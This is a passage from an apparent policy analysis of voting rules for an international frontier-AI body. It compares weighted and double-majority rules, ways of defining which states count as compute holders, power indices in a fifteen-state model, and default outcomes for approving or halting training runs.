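The Seabed Authority's text leaves some doubt about the fourth case. It requires a majority of members "present and voting" in each chamber to reject a mining plan, but for ordinary decisions it refers only to opposition by "a majority" in a chamber. If that also meant a majority of those voting, the two opponents would outnumber the one supporter and block the proposal.

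Abstentions can have an even larger effect in the Green Climate Fund. Suppose all 12 developed-country members support a proposal, three developing-country members oppose it and the other nine abstain. If abstaining members do not count as voting, the proposal has 12 of 15 votes, exactly four-fifths, and only three opponents from one group. It passes without the support of any developing-country member. The same votes would defeat it under the Executive Committee's rule, which requires a majority of those voting in each group.

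If abstaining members counted as voting, the proposal would have only half of the 24 votes and would fail. The Fund's procedures do not define "present and voting", but they describe members as "abstaining from the vote", which suggests that abstentions do not count.

The wording of the rule matters most when governments dislike a proposal but are afraid to oppose it openly. A non-holder that depends on a holder for chips or access to AI models might abstain when it would rather vote against. That abstention helps block the proposal if the rule requires a majority of all non-holders in favour. But if the proposal only has to avoid a majority against, the holder can win by persuading enough non-holders to abstain.

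## What should earn a vote, and who counts as a holder

A body that gives some states more votes than others needs a reason for doing so, and if it divides states into two groups, it needs a rule for who belongs in each. States have claimed votes on the basis of statehood, financial contributions, possession of the technology or goods at issue, large populations and exposure to harm. For frontier AI, the choice among these grounds greatly changes the result.

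| Basis for votes | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each of the 193 UN members | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Population | About 4 percent | About 17 percent |
| Money, as the IMF counts it | 16.5 percent | About 6 percent |
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | About 72 percent | About 10 percent |

The compute shares are estimates from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. There are no comparable figures for exposure to harm, but if everyone faced the same risk, shares of exposure would match the population shares.

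Equal votes for states need the least defence, because international law treats states as equals. *Justifying Inequality as Equality* (Peters, 2020) examines how governments defend unequal votes. One defence is necessity, which Blake and Payton used to explain extra votes for indispensable members. The other appeals to a different kind of equality. In the original European Council of Ministers, West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Reunification later added 16 million people to Germany, but the country got no extra votes. German governments argued for a double majority of states and population, which they said would treat both states and citizens equally. The members agreed to a double majority in 2007. Peters points out that this change made the governments' voting power less equal and gave Germany the most.

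Counting population would have a similar effect in an AI body. China and India together have about 35 percent of the world's people, so they would need few allies to block a decision that required 60 percent.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, make the best-developed case for counting exposure to harm. They argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Feeling strongly about a question earns no extra power. Everyone with a stake, and no one else, should have some say. On this view, citizens have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal, and towns decide local matters because outsiders have little at stake in them.

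They offer three arguments. It is disrespectful to let people who are barely concerned outvote those with a great deal to lose. People also have more control over their own lives if they have more say in what affects them most. The third argument is a theorem. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well off person *i* would be under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as people become better off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, person *i* gets a weight of

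*w*ᵢ = |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the larger sum of *f* over all people wins, because the supporters' combined weight is their total gain in *f* and the opponents' is their total loss in *f*. The function can also favour the worse-off. If *f* is the square root, a fall from 9 to 4 has the same weight as a fall from 121 to 100, because both lower the root by 1.

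Each pair of options needs its own weights, since a person can have a lot at stake in one choice and almost nothing in another. People still need to vote, because the weights measure how much they care about the outcome but not which option they prefer.

Suppose a training run has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in which everyone in the world would lose 100 units of well-being, an expected loss of 1 unit each. People in the holder country, where the developer is based, make up 4 percent of the world's population and also expect to gain 3 units each, while everyone else expects to gain 0.2. If all units count equally, each person in the holder country has a net stake of 2 units in favour of the run, and each person elsewhere has a net stake of 0.8 against it. Weighting votes by these stakes gives people in the holder country two and a half times as much weight per head as anyone else,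 but only about 9 percent of the total. That is more than their share of population but far below the United States' share of compute.

The example also exposes two problems. A person who expected to gain exactly 1 unit from the run would have no stake, and therefore no vote, despite facing the same catastrophe as everyone else. And the weights depend on the chance of catastrophe, which is the fact governments are most likely to dispute. If it were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be 0.1 units, and the holder's citizens would have about 55 percent of the weight instead of 9 percent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey assume that people often know roughly how large the stakes are before they vote, which seems wrong for frontier AI because people disagree as much about the size of the danger as about what to do.

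Brighouse and Fleurbaey assign stakes to people, but the voters in an international body would be governments. If everyone's stake were equal, each government's votes should be proportional to its population. One vote per state would give a citizen of Iceland more than 3,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. Future generations might have the largest stake in avoiding a catastrophe, but they cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent future generations, which would leave each state's share of the votes unchanged.

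They present the principle as a guide and say what matters is that people with more at stake have more power. This looser version seems persuasive for AI. It supports giving non-holders real power over decisions about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't determine whether they should have 50 or 90 percent of the votes.

### What holders can answer

A holder's government could answer that restraint would cost it more than it would cost anyone else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates this year's compute spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP. If a joint body stopped these companies' largest training runs, much of that investment could lose value, while most of the states voting to stop them would have invested almost nothing.

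The stakes principle already allows for this, because what holders lose through restraint is a stake. But it supports extra votes only on decisions that impose that loss. A holder has no obvious claim to extra votes on how quickly developers must report an accident, for example. Compensation modelled on the Multilateral Fund might also replace some of the extra votes. Non-holders would have to find the money, though, and most are poorer than the holders.

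The holders' stronger reply is that they can act alone. A state that can train frontier systems on its own territory needs nobody's permission, so a joint decision binds it only if it joins and stays. If it expected to lose every important vote, it would probably stay out or leave, and the body would be left regulating states with little frontier AI. The argument from necessity is stronger here than it was in Europe, where Germany was asking for more votes in an organisation it already belonged to.

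By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's standard, a holder earns no extra votes by knowing more about AI or by threatening to train alone. They reject extra votes for technical expertise because experts can persuade the voters instead, and they class threats with bribes and manipulation, as influence that a fair system should remove or offset. But they are describing an ideal, and they admit they have no practical way to offset illegitimate influence. Non-holders have to choose between the bodies that holders would accept and no body at all. A body in which a holder could veto some decisions might still prevent accidents.

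A holder's ability to act alone sets the minimum number of votes it will accept, but is no reason to offer it more. Leaving the body frees a holder from its rules but does not protect a non-holder from the holder's accidents. This strengthens non-holders' moral claim to a vote but weakens their bargaining position, because they gain so little by leaving.

### Who is a developing country?

Under a double majority of two groups, a state's influence also depends on which group it is in. A developing country qualified for the Montreal Protocol's Article 5 group if its yearly consumption of the original CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any later time until 1999. Because the limit was per person, a country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still qualify, while a country of a million people using 400 tonnes could not.

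The treaty does not define a developing country. The parties adopted a list at their first meeting, and in 1992 they noted a recommendation to adopt no criteria and to consider applications one by one. After 30 years the results can look odd, since Kuwait is an Article 5 party and Kazakhstan, where average income is much lower, is not.

In October 2023, the United States proposed reclassifying China as a developed country. UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023) records the argument that followed in Nairobi. The US representative said that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals, with leading companies in the industries that used them. China's representative replied that status rested on historical responsibility, and that developing countries' emissions, in total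 or per person, were far smaller than developed countries'. She also said that only the countries concerned had ever asked for a change of status, and that a state violated another's sovereignty by seeking to reclassify it.

Most of the argument was about whether the parties could discuss the proposal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that China wanted it off the agenda and called it an attempt to politicise the treaty. The United States relied on a rule that the agenda must include any item a party proposes before the secretariat circulates the agenda. Several parties agreed the item should stay. Others wanted it removed, and one warned that many more developing countries could be next.

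The co-chair suggested leaving the item on the agenda in square brackets, with a footnote that its inclusion was still pending and that the parties would consult informally. The parties agreed and, according to UNEP, did not discuss the item again in plenary. China kept its status, and the parties never decided whether a majority could have taken it away.

The United States would have had almost no chance of winning a vote. Even if a two-thirds majority had been enough, it would have needed most of the votes to come from developing countries that might fear the same treatment. The proposal also had little to do with voting power, since moving China would have shifted only one vote from one group to the other. But it would have ended China's claim on the Fund and its right to later deadlines.

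### Four tests for a holder of frontier AI

The consumption ceiling has no obvious counterpart in AI, because compute per person is a poor measure of danger. A small country with one enormous data centre could train a system that puts everyone at risk. Four other tests seem more plausible, and each identifies a different kind of control.

A government can inspect the data centres on its territory or cut off their power, so one test of whether a state is a holder is how much compute it hosts. A government can also regulate its domestic companies wherever they build, which suggests counting the compute they own. The state where a frontier developer is based has authority over the people who decide what to train. A state that controls a hard-to-replace part of the chip supply can slow everyone else's progress, even if it cannot train a frontier system itself.

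| | Hosts much compute | Its firms own much compute | Home of a frontier developer | Controls part of chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | Probably | Partly |
| Netherlands | No | No | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Depends on the cut-off | No | No | No |

Only the United States is a holder under all four definitions. If holders were defined by the compute on their territory, China would qualify with a cut-off of 5 percent of the world total, but not with one of 15 percent. China looks much stronger if the test is where developers are based. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, though a notable model need not be at the frontier. China makes its own AI chips, but its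 chip supply depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

The Netherlands qualifies as a holder because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Holder status would reward the country for its power to withhold those machines. But its people would face the same risks as those of any non-holder, and it might vote with the non-holders on safety. Trade figures would be a poor way to identify holders. The trade insurer Atradius finds that Asian economies account for 65 percent of measured exports of AI-enabling goods, but many of these goods also have ordinary uses in computing and manufacturing.

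Taiwan is a more awkward case. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would almost certainly oppose giving it a vote. A body could admit Taiwan as a customs territory, as the World Trade Organization did, or leave one of the most important suppliers without a seat.

Malaysia hosts data centres but does little else in frontier AI. The think tank CSIS described it in *The AI Diffusion Framework* as on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Much of its data centre capacity serves foreign companies. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. A territorial test would credit Malaysia with those chips, an ownership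 test would credit the cloud company's home country, and a test based on use would credit China.

### Shares of compute, and what they miss

The available figures agree that the United States is far ahead, but they measure different things.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| Location of known AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75 percent | 15 percent |
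| Ownership of AI compute | At least 71 percent, for five companies alone | About 11 percent, measured by electrical power |

The top row gives the latest shares, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 from customs records and domestic production data. They cover the whole period since 2022, so they don't show recent changes. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

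The older count of clusters, also from Epoch AI, is 50 percent higher for China, but it covers only the systems researchers could find. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) warns that such data are a lower bound for China, where information about computing infrastructure is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The Chinese figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same ownership data.

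The unit used to measure computing hardware also affects how many votes a country would get. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. A government negotiating for votes would prefer the unit that gives it the larger share.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data leave out smuggled chips, so adding the median estimate would raise the Chinese count by about half, which could easily move China across a cut-off.

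ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Two separate calculations, one based on chip supply and the other on the compute Chinese models would need, each gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the estimate only to within an order of magnitude, which is far too imprecise for a voting formula.

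These figures don't measure who uses the compute or what for. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not settle who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. If votes were weighted by compute, a country with many data centres used to recommend videos could therefore get more votes than one with a single cluster training a frontier system.

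### Moving compute to gain votes

If a body gave each state votes in proportion to the compute on its territory, states and companies would have a new reason to move compute. Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If an American company moved 1 percent of the world's compute from Texas to the Gulf, 1 percent of the votes would move too, although the same company would be running the same systems.

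A holder could also fill its own group with allies by placing data centres in states that depended on it for chips. The data centres could lift those states over the cut-off, and the holder could then count on their votes in the holders' majority. A state that wanted to look like a non-holder could rent its compute abroad.

Ownership is even easier to move, since a company can change it on paper. Epoch AI notes that some data centres belong jointly to technology companies, developers and outside investors, and it assigns them to owners informally. Other owners are hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Anyone applying an ownership test would have to decide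 which country got the votes for Megaspeed's chips.

Giving votes for compute would also encourage states to build more of it, even though the body might exist partly to limit it. Counting only compute from before the agreement would remove this incentive, but the count would soon be out of date. Averaging compute over several years would be a compromise, and would at least reduce the votes a state could gain from a sudden buildup.

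### Keeping a status that no longer fits

If non-holders got chips, access to models or looser limits, a country with a fast-growing AI industry would also want to remain a non-holder for as long as possible. It might have enough influence over its poorer neighbours to swing the non-holders' majority, and so use a vote intended for states without the technology to protect its own developers.

The Montreal Protocol made this problem worse by using one list for deadlines, money and votes. An AI body could use separate lists, so that a state would lose its funding when it became rich and change voting groups when it became a holder. The state would then lose less with each change, so it might resist less.

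Existing holders could have their own reasons to keep the list of holders out of date. If the United States and China were the only two holders, a majority of holders would mean both, so each would have a veto. If a third state joined, any two could outvote the third, and the United States and China would lose their vetoes. Even as rivals, they might therefore both deny that another state had reached the frontier.

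### Who would vote on a change of group

Regular reviews would help only if somebody could act on the results. If a state could change group only at its own request, as China said was the practice under the Montreal Protocol, it would hardly ever give up an advantage. If the whole body decided by double majority, either group could block a change. Letting the state vote on its own case would make a change even harder, but excluding it would leave few voters in a small group. If there were only two holders, the other holder would decide for both.

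A fixed formula would avoid a vote on who counts as a holder, though states would then argue about the data. The formula's results would have to take effect automatically, unlike at the IMF, where new data change no quotas without a further vote. For AI, independent staff could publish each state's figures every two years, and a state that crossed the cut-off in two successive reviews would change group unless a majority of each group voted to stop it. To keep states near the line from switching back and forth, a state could become a holder at, say, 5 percent of world compute and stop being one only at 3 percent.

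Such a procedure would need compulsory reporting by data centres and their customers, because public estimates are too uncertain to decide close cases. Holders might refuse to report for commercial and military reasons. The founding treaty would also have to fix the review dates. No such date existed in Nairobi, so a government had to name another country and ask for the discussion, and the parties never got beyond discussing the agenda.

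## The rules applied to a model AI body

Suppose 15 states set up a body to make decisions about frontier AI. Five are holders: A has 72 percent of the members' compute, B has 16 percent, and C, D and E have 3 percent each. The other ten are non-holders with 0.3 percent each. These numbers are illustrative, though A's and B's shares are close to estimates for the United States and China. All 15 members vote yes or no on every proposal.

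### Who can pass a proposal and who can block it

The table below applies voting rules from existing organisations, with compute in place of money. In the Multilateral Fund's rule, holders and non-holders replace the two groups of countries. The requirement of 85 percent of votes and three-fifths of members comes from the amendment rules of the IMF and the World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*.

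| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute, or 70 percent | A alone | A alone |
| 85 percent of compute | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
| 85 percent of compute and three-fifths of members | A, B and any seven others | A alone, B alone, or any seven members |
| 60 percent of compute and 60 percent of members (the 60/60 rule) | A and any eight others | A alone, or any seven members |
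| Two-thirds of members, with a majority of each group (the two-group rule) | Ten members, including at least three holders and six non-holders | Any three holders, any five non-holders, or any six members |
| One vote per state, simple majority | Any eight members | Any eight members |

When votes follow compute, A can pass any proposal alone if the threshold is 72 percent or lower. At 85 percent it needs B, because A and the 13 other states together have only 84 percent. B would lose this veto if the threshold were one point lower, since A could then pass a proposal with the support of all 13 other states.

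Under the 60/60 rule, B has no more influence than a non-holder, because its 16 percent of compute never changes the result of a vote. A has enough compute to meet the 60 percent compute test alone, and the other 14 states together have only 28 percent. A therefore has a veto, and it needs other states' votes only to meet the test on the number of states.

No state has a veto under the two-group rule. C, D and E can join seven non-holders to outvote A and B, though those ten states have about 11 percent of the compute and A and B have 88 percent. The requirement for a majority in each group blocks 868 of the 4,944 combinations that have at least ten votes, or about 18 percent, compared with 5 percent on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, where the two groups are equal in size.

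With one vote per state, any eight of the ten non-holders can pass a proposal on their own, and the five holders together can neither pass nor block one.

### The Banzhaf shares

The Banzhaf index counts how often each state is critical to a winning coalition. A winning coalition under the 60/60 rule consists of A and at least eight of the 14 other states. There are 6,476 such coalitions, and A is critical to all of them. Any other state is critical only if exactly eight states join A and it is one of the eight. The other seven can come from the remaining 13 states in 1,716 ways, so the 14 states are critical 24,024 times between them, which brings the total including A to 30,500. A's index is therefore 6,476 / 30,500, or 0.212, and each other state's is 1,716 / 30,500, or 0.056.

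The same method gives the rest of this table. The last column shows how many of the 32,768 possible combinations of supporters would pass a proposal.

| Rule | A | B | C, D and E, each | Each non-holder | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute, or 70 percent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 85 percent of compute | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 85 percent of compute and three-fifths of members | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 12.5% |
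| 60/60 rule | 0.212 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 19.8% |
| Two-group rule | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 12.4% |
| One vote per state | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 50% |

A's index is almost the same under the 60/60 rule as under 85 percent with three-fifths of members, but A has a stronger bargaining position under the 60/60 rule. It can choose its eight partners from 14 states and does not need any particular one. Under the other rule, A always needs B's agreement, and B could demand large concessions for it. O'Neill and Peleg similarly argue that when small members compete to be a large one's ally, each can demand less the more of them there are.

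### Power to block and power to start

The index mixes two kinds of power that matter separately for AI. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, argues for keeping them apart, using measures that the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. Let *W* be the number of winning coalitions in a body of *n* members, and *c*ᵢ the number to which member *i* is critical. Then

power to prevent action = *c*ᵢ / *W*

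power to initiate action = *c*ᵢ / (2ⁿ − *W*)

A member's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if it withdrew its vote. Its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it added its vote. Under a simple majority the two are equal, because half of all coalitions win. Under a higher threshold fewer coalitions win, so the power to block is greater than the power to initiate.

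| Rule | A: prevent | A: initiate | Non-holder: prevent | Non-holder: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute, or 70 percent | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 85 percent of compute | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 85 percent of compute and three-fifths of members | 100% | 14% | 23% | 3% |
| 60/60 rule | 100% | 25% | 26% | 7% |
| Two-group rule | 47% | 7% | 39% | 6% |
| One vote per state | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

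A can block every proposal under the first four rules, but its power to get one adopted falls from total to between a seventh and a third once it needs partners. A non-holder is about four times as good at preventing action as at initiating it under the 60/60 rule, and about seven times as good under the two-group rule. A and the non-holders therefore do best when a failed vote produces the outcome they want.

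These figures assume that states vote independently, but some holders might depend on A for chips. If two of C, D and E always voted with A, they and A could block every proposal under the two-group rule, so A would have a veto in practice. If C, D and E all voted with A under the 60/60 rule, A would need only five more members, or half of the non-holders, to pass a proposal.

A might want something in return for giving up a formal veto. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reports that founding treaties tend to use vetoes and exit clauses as substitutes, so A would probably ask for an easy way to leave the body.

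### Changing the numbers

Now suppose A has 50 percent of the compute and B has 38, while everyone else's share stays the same.

| Rule | With 72 and 16 percent | With 50 and 38 percent |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute | A decides alone | A needs one other state, and any will do |
| 70 percent of compute | A decides alone | A and B decide together |
| 85 percent of compute, with or without three-fifths of members | A and B each have a veto | No change |
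| 60/60 rule | A needs any eight others | A needs B and any seven others, or C, D, E and at least five non-holders |
| Two-group rule, or one vote per state | Compute has no effect | No change |

Requiring a simple majority of compute still leaves A almost unconstrained. A has exactly half the compute, so it cannot pass anything alone, but the other 14 states together cannot pass anything without it. One non-holder with 0.3 percent is enough to give A a majority. If that state asked for too much, A could turn to any of the other 13.

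The results change most under the 60/60 rule. A still has a veto, because any state with more than 40 percent of the compute has one, but it can now win without B only if C, D, E and at least five of the ten non-holders support it. A, C, D and E have 59 percent of the compute. Four non-holders would bring them past 60 percent, but they need a fifth to reach nine members. If C, D or E refuses, A cannot win without B, because the remaining states reach only 59 percent even with all ten non-holders.

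| 60/60 rule | A | B | C, D and E, each | Each non-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index with 72 and 16 percent | 0.212 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Index with 50 and 38 percent | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

B's index more than doubles, and C, D and E gain a little because A needs all three of them to pass a proposal without B. The non-holders lose a fifth of their index, although nothing about them has changed. The more even balance between A and B makes them less useful to A, which now usually has to reach agreement with B first. If B gained slightly more than two further points at A's expense, both A and B would have a veto.

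Adjusting the threshold helps less here than at the IMF. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated every IMF member's Banzhaf index at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent and found that power came closest to quotas at 58 or 59 percent. With the model's original numbers, A has all the power at both thresholds. At 75 percent, A would need one partner, which could be B, C, D, E or all ten non-holders acting together. A's index would then be about 0.79, close to its share of compute, but B and C would each have an index of about 0.05, even though B has more than five times C's compute.

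The two-group rule is unaffected by changes in compute only if the groups stay the same. If a higher cut-off made C, D and E non-holders, A and B would be the only holders, and each would have a veto. They would still need eight of the other 13 states to pass anything. The share of combinations that pass would fall from 12.4 to 7.3 percent, and C, D and E could no longer join with the non-holders to outvote A and B. A would therefore have good reason to prefer a high cut-off, even if it had no objection to the voting rule itself.

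### What happens when a vote fails

Suppose a developer in A wants to start a large run and A's government supports it. If the members must vote to stop the run, A can protect it under any rule that gives A a veto. If the run needs the members' approval, a veto doesn't help A, and seven non-holders can block the run under the 60/60 rule, or five under the two-group rule.

Requiring a vote to approve a run has a very different effect from requiring a vote to stop one, even if no state has a fixed position. If each state voted by coin toss under the 60/60 rule, about 20 runs in 100 would go ahead when approval was required, and about 80 in 100 when a vote was required to stop them. Under the two-group rule, the figures would be about 12 and 88.

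The default makes no difference under a simple majority of states when all 15 vote, because one side always has at least eight votes. It also makes no difference when more than half of the compute, or 70 percent of it, is enough to decide, because A's side then always wins. It matters under the rules in between, where a motion and its opposite can both fail. These are also the rules holders and non-holders are most likely to consider as compromises.

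### Four decisions under each default

The next table shows one plausible split of the votes on each of four decisions. C, D and E do not always vote the same way.

| Decision | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute level above which training needs approval | C, D, E and eight non-holders | A, B and two non-holders |
| Let a training run in A go ahead | A, C, D, E and three non-holders | B and seven non-holders |
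| Halt a run in A in an emergency | B, C, D and eight non-holders | A, E and two non-holders |
| Share access to frontier systems with non-holders | E and all ten non-holders | A, B, C and D |

In the results table, the first word in each cell shows the outcome if the change needs a vote in its favour. The second shows the outcome if the change takes effect unless the members vote against it.

| Rule | Does the level fall? | Does the run go ahead? | Does the run halt? | Do non-holders get access? |
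|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of compute, or 70 percent | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| 85 percent of compute | No / No | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / No |
| 85 percent of compute and three-fifths of members | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 60/60 rule | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Two-group rule | Yes / Yes | No / Yes | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| One vote per state | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

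Reversing the default changes 12 of the 24 results. Under the two rules that combine a share of compute with a share of members, it changes all four decisions, so the outcome depends more on the default than on the votes. Different divisions of votes would change these results. If the members were nearly unanimous, for example, the default would matter much less.

#### Lowering the level for approval

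A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, shows what the members might vote on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval for training runs that use more than 10²² calculations in total and ban those that use more than 10²⁴. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower figure.

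Governments would probably argue about these figures from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower compute thresholds than existing legislation does. A body that started with thresholds from national laws could therefore face early demands to lower them.

If lowering the level requires a vote, A can keep it where it is under any of the first four rules. But leaving the level unchanged would gradually relax the limit and let the risk grow as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a training run just under the level after two years could produce a system that would have taken nine times as many calculations at the start.

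The members could instead agree at the outset that the level will fall on a set date unless they vote to keep it. The first version of the Montreal Protocol protected a future cut in CFCs in this way. A and B have 88 percent of the compute in the model, but only two non-holders side with them, so under the 60/60 rule they would need five more members to keep the old level. A's veto would not help, because the level would fall without any proposal for A to block.

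An automatic cut, however, could restrict too much. After two cuts, each to a third of the previous level, a run of less than a day on the same 16 chips would reach the new level, and small laboratories might need permission for ordinary research. If algorithms had stopped improving, the members would be restricting systems no more capable than those they had previously left unrestricted, and seven members could block a correction.

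#### Approving one training run

In the example, A supports a run that B and seven non-holders oppose. If the run needs the members' permission, they refuse it under every rule except those that let A decide alone. If the run can go ahead unless the members block it, only the one-vote-per-state rule lets them do so. The eight opponents are a majority of the members, but they fall short of the 60 percent and two-thirds thresholds.

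Under the 85 percent rule with approval required, B could refuse every run in A for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as holding back a rival, and A could do the same to B. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. Their draft would require written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors for each run above 10²² calculations, and either side could withhold it. But the draft allows a presumption of approval for activities such as work on medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so the default would depend on the purpose of the run.

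The 60/60 rule would give the two largest holders unequal power over each other. A could refuse any run in B without support from other members, while B would need six other members to refuse a run in A.

A procedure like the GEF's project review, which any four Council members can request, could combine the two defaults. In the model, a run would start automatically unless four states objected within a set period. If they did, it would need approval from nine members and from holders of 60 percent of the compute. Routine runs would avoid a vote, but the seven non-holders in the example could force one and block the run. The GEF gives Council members four weeks to raise concerns about final project documents. A developer with expensive chips sitting idle would probably press for a shorter period.

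#### Halting a run in an emergency

The default matters most for a halt, because there may be no time to negotiate. In the example, 11 of the 15 members, including three holders, want to stop the run. If stopping it requires a motion to pass, they succeed under the two-group rule and under one vote per state, but A can block them under the other four rules. If the run stops first and restarting it requires a vote, A can restart it only under a rule that lets A decide alone.

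The dangerous run may also be in B. Under the 85 percent rule, a vote to halt it would fail even if all 14 other members supported it, because together they hold only 84 percent of the compute. Under the 60/60 rule, A and eight others could stop a run in B, but the other members could not stop a run in A without A's consent.

Under the 60/60 rule, excluding a state from votes on its own runs would take the veto from A but give it to B. Without A, B has 16 of the remaining 28 points of compute, or 57 percent, and the other holders and non-holders together have only 43 percent. In the example B supports the halt, so the motion would pass, but B could defeat it if it had reached a private bargain with A.

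Leech discusses a more radical rule, the fire alarm, which any one person can set off. Coleman's measures allow for this because they do not require a threshold above half. In the model, each state would have complete power to start a halt but almost none to prevent one. Of the 32,767 combinations of votes that would cause a halt, a state could block only the one in which it alone had raised the alarm. If a single state could only stop a run, and restarting it took a larger majority, opposing groups could not pass contradictory decisions.

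Giving each of the fifteen states an alarm would create too many chances for abuse. B could halt every run in A, and a non-holder could demand chips in return for letting a run continue. Limiting how long a halt lasts would reduce the damage. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body tighten the compute limits at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless it was approved by the United States and China, the two main holders and the first members of the governing council.

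The same technical body could order a pause in a training run until it judged the run safe. However, the draft gives each council member a veto over the body's decisions. On a plain reading, either government could use that veto to lift a pause on a run in its own territory.

#### Sharing access with non-holders

Access is the only one of the four decisions that all ten non-holders support but lose under the two-group rule. They need the support of three holders and have only E. With one vote per state, they win easily. Under the other rules, A can refuse.

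If members have access unless the body votes to withhold it, the non-holders can block that vote under every rule with a test based on the number of members, because A, B, C and D have 94 percent of the compute but are only four of the 15 states. Under the 85 percent rule without such a test, the non-holders lose because A and B together have enough votes to withhold access.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, sales of AI chips between members would be approved by default, although the technical body would track the chips and monitor large clusters. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the agreement of the whole governing council. Sales to states outside the agreement would be refused by default. Treating equipment more strictly than chips seems sensible, since a state that left the agreement could use its existing chips for only a few years but could keep making new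 ones with the equipment.

A default in favour of access would also need rules on who receives it and on what terms. Otherwise A could offer better access to eight of the ten non-holders and, under the 60/60 rule, use their votes to pass whatever else it wanted. The other two would get nothing and could not block it. If the founding treaty guaranteed equal access to all members, A could not trade better access for votes. But A would still have to supply the chips or open its systems, and a failed vote would not make that happen.

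## Voting rules in published proposals for international AI bodies

Some proposals for an international AI body are modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States led the technology by a wide margin and could have built the system alone, much as a leading holder of frontier AI could train systems without anyone's permission. The United States still accepted a voting rule that required the support of some of its allies for the most important decisions.

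### The United States plus 12.5 percent

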